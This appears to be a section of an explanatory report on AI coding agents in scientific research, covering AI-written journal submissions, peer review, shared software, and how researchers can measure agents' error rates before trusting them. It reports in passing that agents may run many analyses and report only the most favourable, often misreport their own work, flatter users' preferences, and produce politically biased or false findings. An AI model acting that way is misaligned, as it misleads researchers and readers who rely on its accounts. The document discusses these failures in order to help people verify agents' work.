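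Editors used to be able to treat a long analysis as a sign that the author had put in serious work. Suppose half of a journal's submissions come from careful researchers, who always include twenty robustness checks, and half from careless ones, a fifth of whom include them too. An editor who sees the checks can be 83% sure that the author is careful. If agents make the checks so easy that nine in ten careless researchers include them, that falls to 53%, close to the 50% the editor would assume without seeing any checks. The checks may still be useful evidence about the result.

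AI has already made tailored job applications less useful for identifying strong workers, according to research by Galdin and Silbert cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which models how AI affects scientific evaluation. University hiring committees may find publication lists less informative too. The Brookings commentators mention a proposal to give more weight to talks, where candidates have to show that they understand their work.

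Producing a whole paper is also becoming easy. In *The Paper Factory*, Wilmers and Engzell describe a group of agents that can turn a single prompt into a complete quantitative social science paper, using rules of thumb that researchers have written down. Wilmers and Engzell see advantages, including more robustness checks and making risky ideas easier to try, but doubt that scientific institutions are ready. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire*, another project, Autonomous Policy Evaluation, reported producing more than 400 economics papers with AI in two months.

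*Organization Science*, a management journal, has published the most detailed figures on submissions. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the journal received 42% more manuscripts in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years, comparing January to the following November in each case. The paper uses a detector, Pangram, to estimate how much AI contributed to each abstract. Papers with AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the growth. The table covers submissions after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

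| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers before review, probably without knowing that AI had written them. The last column exaggerates the difference, however, because about a third of the papers sent to reviewers in the highest group had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, compared with 6% in the lowest group. Of the rest, 15% in the highest group were invited to revise, compared with 23% in the lowest.

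AI writing may not be why these papers did poorly. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision, so heavy use may mainly identify authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway. Pangram also can't detect AI-written code, so it would count a paper as human work if its author wrote every sentence but let an agent run the whole analysis. Editors would find such papers harder to screen out, because an agent's search can bias an analysis that still looks sound to a specialist.

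### Screening, quotas and disclosure

According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), if researchers produce *k* times as many plausible papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available to check each paper falls to about 1/*k* of what it was. At the rate submissions to *Organization Science* have grown, each paper would get 30% less time.

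Reviewers can use AI to save time, but it may weaken their reports. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews had become more common and focused more on theory and less on data, although an agent's mistakes are most likely to be in the data. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), an economic model, suggests that once AI can write a convincing report, more people will agree to review and then do little work, so the journal will get more reports but less information. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a model to show that an AI reviewer that favors papers agreeing with its own answer would reject the ones that could correct it.

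Authors can also run an AI reviewer before they submit. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) quotes the economist Luis Garicano's prediction that a journal's AI referee will then "find nothing new". Science would still benefit if authors fixed real errors first, but passing the AI review would no longer help editors choose between papers.

Some journals and repositories have begun to limit submissions or charge for them. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares the two methods. An author with five manuscripts and a quota of two will normally submit the best two. With a fee, the author submits every paper that seems worth the price. Lawford derives a condition under which, for the same amount of reviewing, papers submitted under a quota are at least as valuable on average as those submitted under a fee.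 But a quota prevents an author with five excellent papers from submitting them all, and fees can shut out some authors completely.

The preprint server arXiv requires authors to report significant use of AI to generate text, holds them responsible for the content and doesn't accept AI systems as authors. The Brookings commentators expect such disclosures to become as common as declarations of conflicts of interest, although they find it hard to say which uses of a coding agent authors should declare. Gartenberg and colleagues point out that disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers.

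Journals also have few ways to check what authors disclose. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite stronger warnings. Scientists have more to lose than these paid participants, but a journal can't record their screens. One of the editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) proposed a journal for work done entirely by people, alongside journals that allow AI, but it would have the same difficulty checking how the work was done.

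Even an honest statement about AI use may be too vague. "A coding agent assisted with the analysis" could describe an agent that ran one regression as instructed, or one that tried 100 and reported the most favourable. Wilmers and Engzell want AI use to be open to audit, and Hogg thinks researchers may have to publish every exchange with a model, like a laboratory notebook. For an empirical paper, the prompts and the log of analyses would be most useful, because readers could use them to check whether the agent ran one regression or 100.

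### Shared software

Agents have made it much easier to rewrite old scientific programs, but someone still has to maintain the new versions. Li and colleagues warn that many similar rewrites could leave a program's users, and the experts who keep it reliable, split across different versions.

If 1,000 laboratories use the same program and each has a 1% chance of noticing a particular bug in a given year, someone will almost certainly find it that year. If the laboratories instead split evenly among ten rewrites that all contain the bug, there is a 37% chance that nobody using a given version will notice it that year. When someone finds the bug in one version, the other nine stay wrong unless their owners hear about it. The rewrites are likely to share bugs because developers often accept a rewrite only if its output matches the original's, including any mistakes.

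Having the original project accept the changes avoids most of this. MHCflurry's developers released its new version as an ordinary update, so users didn't have to choose between two programs. Changes to cyvcf2, a Python library for reading and writing files of genetic variants, also became part of the original project. GPT-5.5 had replaced the library's outdated system for building and installing it.

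Rustar-aligner is a separate replacement for STAR, which no longer had active developers who could accept such large changes. A new community group has since taken responsibility for rustar-aligner. But laboratories that stay with STAR won't receive the new program's fixes, and papers will have to state which program produced their results. Li and colleagues advise developers to contact the existing maintainers early, and to start a separate version only if it has a clear owner and a maintenance plan.

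Maintainers can't always keep up with contributions. The Brookings commentators mention that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws after a flood of technical-sounding but incorrect reports. Even a careful rewrite may be unwelcome if a volunteer has to review 10,000 changed lines. Agents can help with maintenance, as they did for cyvcf2, but they can't take responsibility for it. Hogg trusts astropy, a shared Python library for astronomy, partly because its authors have careers and reputations at stake.

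### What is research for?

Whether scientists should delegate work depends partly on its purpose. Hogg has heard colleagues say that a model can do a task "better than a graduate student". He objects that students are there to learn, so their work has to benefit them as well as the project.

He also claims that astrophysicists don't do research to find out the answers. In his view, anyone able to earn a doctorate in the field could make far more money elsewhere and pay several astrophysicists to find the answers faster, so people who do the research themselves must want to do it. Nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old.

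Hogg rejects both letting machines do most of the research and banning them. If machines did most of the research, they would produce new knowledge, but people would stop becoming astrophysicists and the field would end as a human activity. He doubts that people could work alongside them, because machines might eventually write papers up to a billion times as fast as one person. He admits, though, that there may not be enough good ideas for that many papers. A ban would require constant policing and violate academic freedom. Hogg doesn't propose a policy, but he likes a colleague's suggestion that researchers ask a model only for help they would ask of a colleague who isn't a coauthor.

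The argument about money is weak, because a person can want both to know the answer and to be the one who finds it. The public, which pays for much of the research, may care about the answers even if astrophysicists don't. Hogg accepts that scientists owe their funders an efficient use of money, and that this conflicts somewhat with putting students first.

Hogg also limits his claim to fields without practical applications. A patient benefits from a better cancer vaccine whether a student or an agent identified its target, so medical researchers have a stronger reason to delegate. But medicine also needs people trained to tell when a prediction is wrong, because errors can harm patients. Hogg instead values training as part of the purpose of research.

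Social scientists seem more confident that AI will produce papers than that it will improve their field. In Anthropic's early 2026 survey, 88% gave a score above 5 out of 10 when asked whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers. When asked whether it will make the social sciences better, 70% gave a lower score than they had for productivity. This could be because an extra paper helps its author's career, while the whole field shares the work of reviewing and reading it. Those 70% may still expect AI to improve the field, since they would include someone who answered 9 to the first question and 7 to the second. The respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than other researchers.

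## How can a researcher decide when to trust an agent?

A researcher can trust an agent with a kind of task if few of the results that pass their checks are wrong and they can tolerate the errors that remain. This depends on the checks as much as on the agent. Researchers can estimate how good both are by using tasks with known answers and planting errors. But small trials leave a lot of uncertainty, and the estimates may not apply to a new model or a different kind of task.

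### Too much trust and too little

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on automation in workplaces such as cockpits and control rooms, where operators decide when to rely on a machine. Their trust is calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. For a coding agent, this means relying on it about as much as its record on the task at hand justifies.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In research, over-reliance can put a wrong number into a paper that other people build on. O'Brien and colleagues note that coding errors have already forced retractions in healthcare and public policy. Under-reliance wastes time, because the researcher redoes correct work by hand or drops a useful analysis. Barnes thinks that distrusting AI so much that accurate research goes unsubmitted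 is arguably worse than validating too little. That is debatable, because a researcher can still submit a correct result later, while a published false result may mislead readers even after a correction.

Both mistakes can be measured. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies the automation research to legal AI, uses one rate for how often people accept correct output and another for how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything from an agent that is right 97% of the time will also be right 97% of the time, because they accept all of its correct output, but they will catch none of its errors.

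*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured how often teams playing a question-answering game misjudged AI advice. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice led them to abandon 1.7% of their correct answers. Teams that were good at the questions weren't necessarily good at using AI. Some strong teams ignored too much correct advice, and some weak ones accepted too much wrong advice. The game's organizers could count both kinds of mistake because they knew the answers. Researchers usually don't, so they need to create situations where they can count their own mistakes.

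Trust can also be right by luck. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that workload, earlier experience and interface design also affect trust. A tired researcher who accepts a script because the agent's summary sounds confident may well be right, but would probably have accepted a faulty script too. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on AI when checking its output takes more effort. In their own survey, confidence was only weakly related to how many checks people reported.

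### Trust in a task and a check

An agent can be reliable at one task and poor at another, as Opus 5's scores on general and scientific software showed. Within one project, agents translated existing functions of the statistics package bayesm with little help, but their first version of a new method was inadequate. Automation researchers recommend trusting each function of a system according to its abilities, instead of trusting the system as a whole.

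How far to trust an agent depends just as much on how its work can be checked. Ding and colleagues rank the ways of verifying an AI system's scientific claims, with formal proof at the top, followed by software tests and physical experiments. Human judgement and a model's own opinion come near the bottom. If an agent writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line, readers don't have to trust the agent, only confirm that it proved the intended theorem. At the other extreme, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

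Trusting an agent under stated conditions is more useful than trusting it in general. For example, a laboratory might trust Claude Code with Opus 5.5 to convert its survey files, provided the row counts match and ten rows agree with a manual conversion. That decision doesn't cover letting the same agent choose which respondents to exclude.

### Four questions before delegating

Before handing over a task, a researcher can ask how often the agent makes errors on such tasks, how likely someone is to notice an error, how serious an error would be, and whether it can be undone. The table gives answers for four common tasks. These are judgements based on the experiments and projects described so far, because nobody has measured error rates for these exact tasks.

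| Task | How often is it wrong? | Would someone notice? | What would an error cost? | Can the researcher undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory plot | Rarely | Often, if they know the data | A few minutes | Yes, by redrawing it |
| Data-cleaning script | Sometimes | Rarely, without a specific check | Every later result could be wrong | Yes, if the raw data are safe and nothing is published |
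| Rewritten simulation | Often in early versions | Usually, where the old program gives an answer | Wrong results for every user | Easily before release, with difficulty afterwards |
| Causal estimate | The code rarely, the choice of analysis perhaps often | Rarely | A false conclusion | Only partly, once people have acted on it |

How much a researcher should check an agent's output depends on what the output is for, even when the code stays the same. A quick look is enough for an exploratory plot. If the same plot goes into an article, an error does more harm and is harder to undo, so the researcher should confirm that the plot uses the current data and recompute a few of the points.

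A cleaning script needs more care because its errors are hard to see and affect every later step. Counting the rows and working through a small case by hand make errors easier to notice, and keeping a copy of the raw data where the agent can't reach it helps the researcher undo them. These precautions take little effort, so a researcher can reasonably delegate the script without first knowing how often the agent gets it wrong.

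Rewriting a simulation can be a good task to delegate even if the first version contains many errors, as long as the researcher can find them by comparing its results with the old program's. But the comparison only justifies trusting the new program under the conditions tested. Outside them, users are relying on the agent's work without a check. For example, the cosmology solver that an agent wrote over several days closely matched the older program on several outputs, but not under all conditions.

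A causal estimate, such as the effect of a minimum wage on jobs, is the hardest case because correct code can still give a misleading answer. The agent may have run many sound analyses and picked the one with the most striking result, and reading the script wouldn't reveal that. If the researcher decides on the analysis in advance and has the agent write only the code, checking the code covers most of what the agent did.

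### What a passed check is worth

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 20% of them are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong ones and passes all the correct ones. It rejects 160 outputs and passes 840, of which 40 (about 4.8%) are wrong.

A second check improves on this only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If it is independent and just as good, it catches 32 of the remaining 40 errors, leaving 8 wrong outputs among 808, or about 1%. If it tends to miss the same errors as the first check and catches only 20% of the remaining ones, 32 wrong outputs are left among 832, or 3.8%.

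| Checks passed | Outputs passed | Wrong outputs among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| One | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Two, independent | 808 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Two, with shared blind spots | 832 | 32 | 3.8% |

If a share *e* of an agent's outputs is wrong, and a check catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and passes all the correct ones, the share of passed outputs that are wrong is *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*). With a check that catches 80% of wrong outputs, about 0.4% of passed outputs are wrong if the agent errs 2% of the time, and about 17% are wrong if it errs half the time. A researcher therefore needs to know how often the agent errs, as well as how good the check is, to tell how much to trust a passed output.

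Real checks also reject some correct work. If the check in the example rejected a tenth of the correct outputs, a third of its 240 rejections would be mistaken. A researcher who discarded everything it rejected would rely on the agent too little. It is better to treat a rejection as a reason to look more closely.

Shared blind spots are the most dangerous case in practice, because two passed checks feel reassuring. In the question-answering game, when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Two AI reviewers that read the same misleading summary of an analysis could have a similar effect on a researcher. A row count and a case worked out by hand are more likely to be independent, because they depend on different things going right. But both could still miss the error if the researcher misunderstands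 what a blank entry means.

### Measuring the error rate

A researcher can estimate an agent's error rate most directly by giving it tasks whose answers are already known. A laboratory could take 20 carefully checked data-cleaning scripts from finished projects and ask the agent to produce the same tables from the raw files. The tasks should be as difficult as ordinary work and include the kind of vague request a busy colleague would write. Unpublished projects are best, since a published answer might be in the model's training data. The laboratory should keep the old results out of the agent's folder and decide beforehand which differences count as errors.

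Suppose the agent gets all 20 trial tasks right. An agent with a true error rate of 14% would still do this about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 95% standard, the trial rules out only error rates above about 14%. For *n* tasks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Tasks without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with the record |
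|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single error in 20 tasks raises the limit to about 22%. These figures hold only if the tasks are independent and typical of later ones. Twenty files from the same survey may all share an odd feature, and then they provide little more information than one file.

A group can measure the check in the same way by planting errors. One member puts realistic faults into some scripts, such as a filter that drops closed restaurants, and another reviews the scripts in the usual way without knowing which are faulty. If the reviewer finds 16 of 20 faults, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but it could plausibly be as low as 60%. At 60%, about 9% of the passed outputs in the earlier example would be wrong instead of 4.8%. Faults that make the script crash would exaggerate the catch rate. The scripts without faults show how often the reviewer rejects correct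 work.

To check statistical findings, a researcher can shuffle the treatment among participants, as Gunsilius and colleagues did. The researcher can then run the agent with the usual prompt on 20 shuffled datasets and count how many of the main findings are significant. If the agent weren't selecting its results, about one in 20 would be significant, and four or more would occur less than 2% of the time. This measures how strongly the prompt and the agent together bias the findings towards striking results, which an ordinary test of the code can't do.

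Repeated runs show how much the output depends on chance. If five runs give three different answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least two of the runs are wrong. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because the agent may make the same mistake every time, so running one task 20 times can't replace testing the agent on 20 different tasks.

A log of delegated tasks adds evidence from everyday work. For each task, it can record the model, harness version, type of task, checks, any errors found and time spent checking. The agent shouldn't record the outcome itself, since agents often misreport their work. The log includes only the errors people found, so it makes the agent look more reliable than it is, especially if nobody checked carefully. Independently redoing a random one in ten of the accepted outputs gives a fairer estimate.

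### How long a measurement lasts

Queen and Zou's retest of 50 published findings is the best evidence on how quickly findings about language models go out of date. They counted a finding as expired if the overall trend showed a fifth or less of the original effect remaining in the latest models. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most had expired or weakened considerably within 15 months of publication.

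Most of the findings that no longer hold described things that models couldn't do. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied in short literature reviews were fake, whereas GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent any. Most of the findings that still hold concern models' preferences and judgements. The finding that models' praise follows the user's preferences became stronger. A scientist who tried an agent in 2024 and gave up may therefore rely too little on newer ones for routine code. But it would be risky to assume that every weakness fades at the same rate, particularly any tendency to give users the answer they want. The 50 findings are also not a random sample, and they concern language models in general rather than coding agents doing research.

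Gunsilius and colleagues saw a similar change when they repeated the persona experiment on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects on support for welfare, while 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive effects. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. But Luna also reported a false finding in nearly every simulated trial, a more serious problem that a researcher testing only for political bias would have missed.

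Academic publishing adds to the delay. In a commentary on Queen and Zou, Stephen Turner mentions an April 2026 article in which doctoral students outperformed generative AI on life science questions. The only model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that an old study may remain the best evidence about the system it tested. It becomes misleading when readers apply it to today's language models. For the same reason, a laboratory should record which model is good at cleaning data, not just that "the agent" is.

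A change in the harness can make an agent less reliable even if the model stays the same. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) traces complaints about worse responses to three changes in the company's software: a change to how much reasoning the model did by default, a bug that dropped earlier reasoning from the session, and an added instruction to be less wordy. The changes did not affect people who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20, 2026, but until then, a researcher relying on an error rate measured before the changes would have trusted Claude Code too much.

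Switching to another harness doesn't always make much difference. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes an experiment at Shandong University with three harnesses and nearly 500 programming tasks. The most elaborate harness and the simplest had success rates within five percentage points of each other, though the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same setup. If a researcher tries a new harness on a few tasks and gets different results, the difference may therefore be due only to chance.

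Old models also disappear, so researchers can't repeat the original measurement. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in one study, which ran from May 30 to June 11, 2026, were no longer available by August 17. The test tasks are therefore more useful to keep than the score. When a new model arrives, a laboratory can run the same 20 tasks on it and compare the results. A few errors should make the researchers cautious, but if there are no errors, the 14% upper limit on the error rate still applies. A new kind of task needs new test tasks, even if the model and the harness haven't changed.

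### Does measuring cost more than it saves?

These checks may take longer than writing the code by hand. Barnes notes that in minutes an agent can write thousands of lines that a person needs days or weeks to validate. Measuring the error rate adds to that work, and a new model may arrive before the laboratory has finished.

Whether a trial is worth the time depends mainly on how often the task recurs. Suppose a trial of 20 known tasks takes half an hour per task, or 10 hours, and a laboratory repeats it for three new models a year. The trials then take 30 hours a year. If the laboratory delegates 200 similar scripts a year, that is 9 minutes per script. If a researcher delegates only ten, it is 3 hours per script, and the researcher would do better to spend that time checking each script thoroughly. For a one-off task, a careful check of the result is more useful than an estimate of the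 agent's general reliability.

The objection is stronger when a researcher measures an agent in order to stop checking it. Suppose a half-hour check catches 80% of errors, and each error it misses takes 20 hours to repair later. If 20% of scripts are wrong, the check saves an average of 3.2 hours of repairs per script (0.2 × 0.8 × 20). If 1% are wrong, it saves about 10 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 3%. But a researcher would need 95 tasks in a row without an error to show that the true rate is below that, so 20 are far too few. For most researchers, a good record with one model is not enough to justify dropping a quick check.

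Smaller measurements can still help a group decide where to spend time on checking. If a colleague plants ten faults and the group finds only two, the group has learned in an afternoon that its usual check is inadequate. Keeping the log takes little extra work, since every output people check thoroughly also counts as a trial. Groups that do the same kind of work could share their test tasks and divide the work.

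The calculation also includes only the researcher's own hours. If a false result about a drug or a minimum wage reaches the public, most of the harm may fall on patients or workers, and a later correction may not fully undo it. In such cases a check can be worth doing even if it takes longer than the agent saved. If nobody has time to check, the researcher can give the agent a smaller part of the work or leave the result out of the paper.
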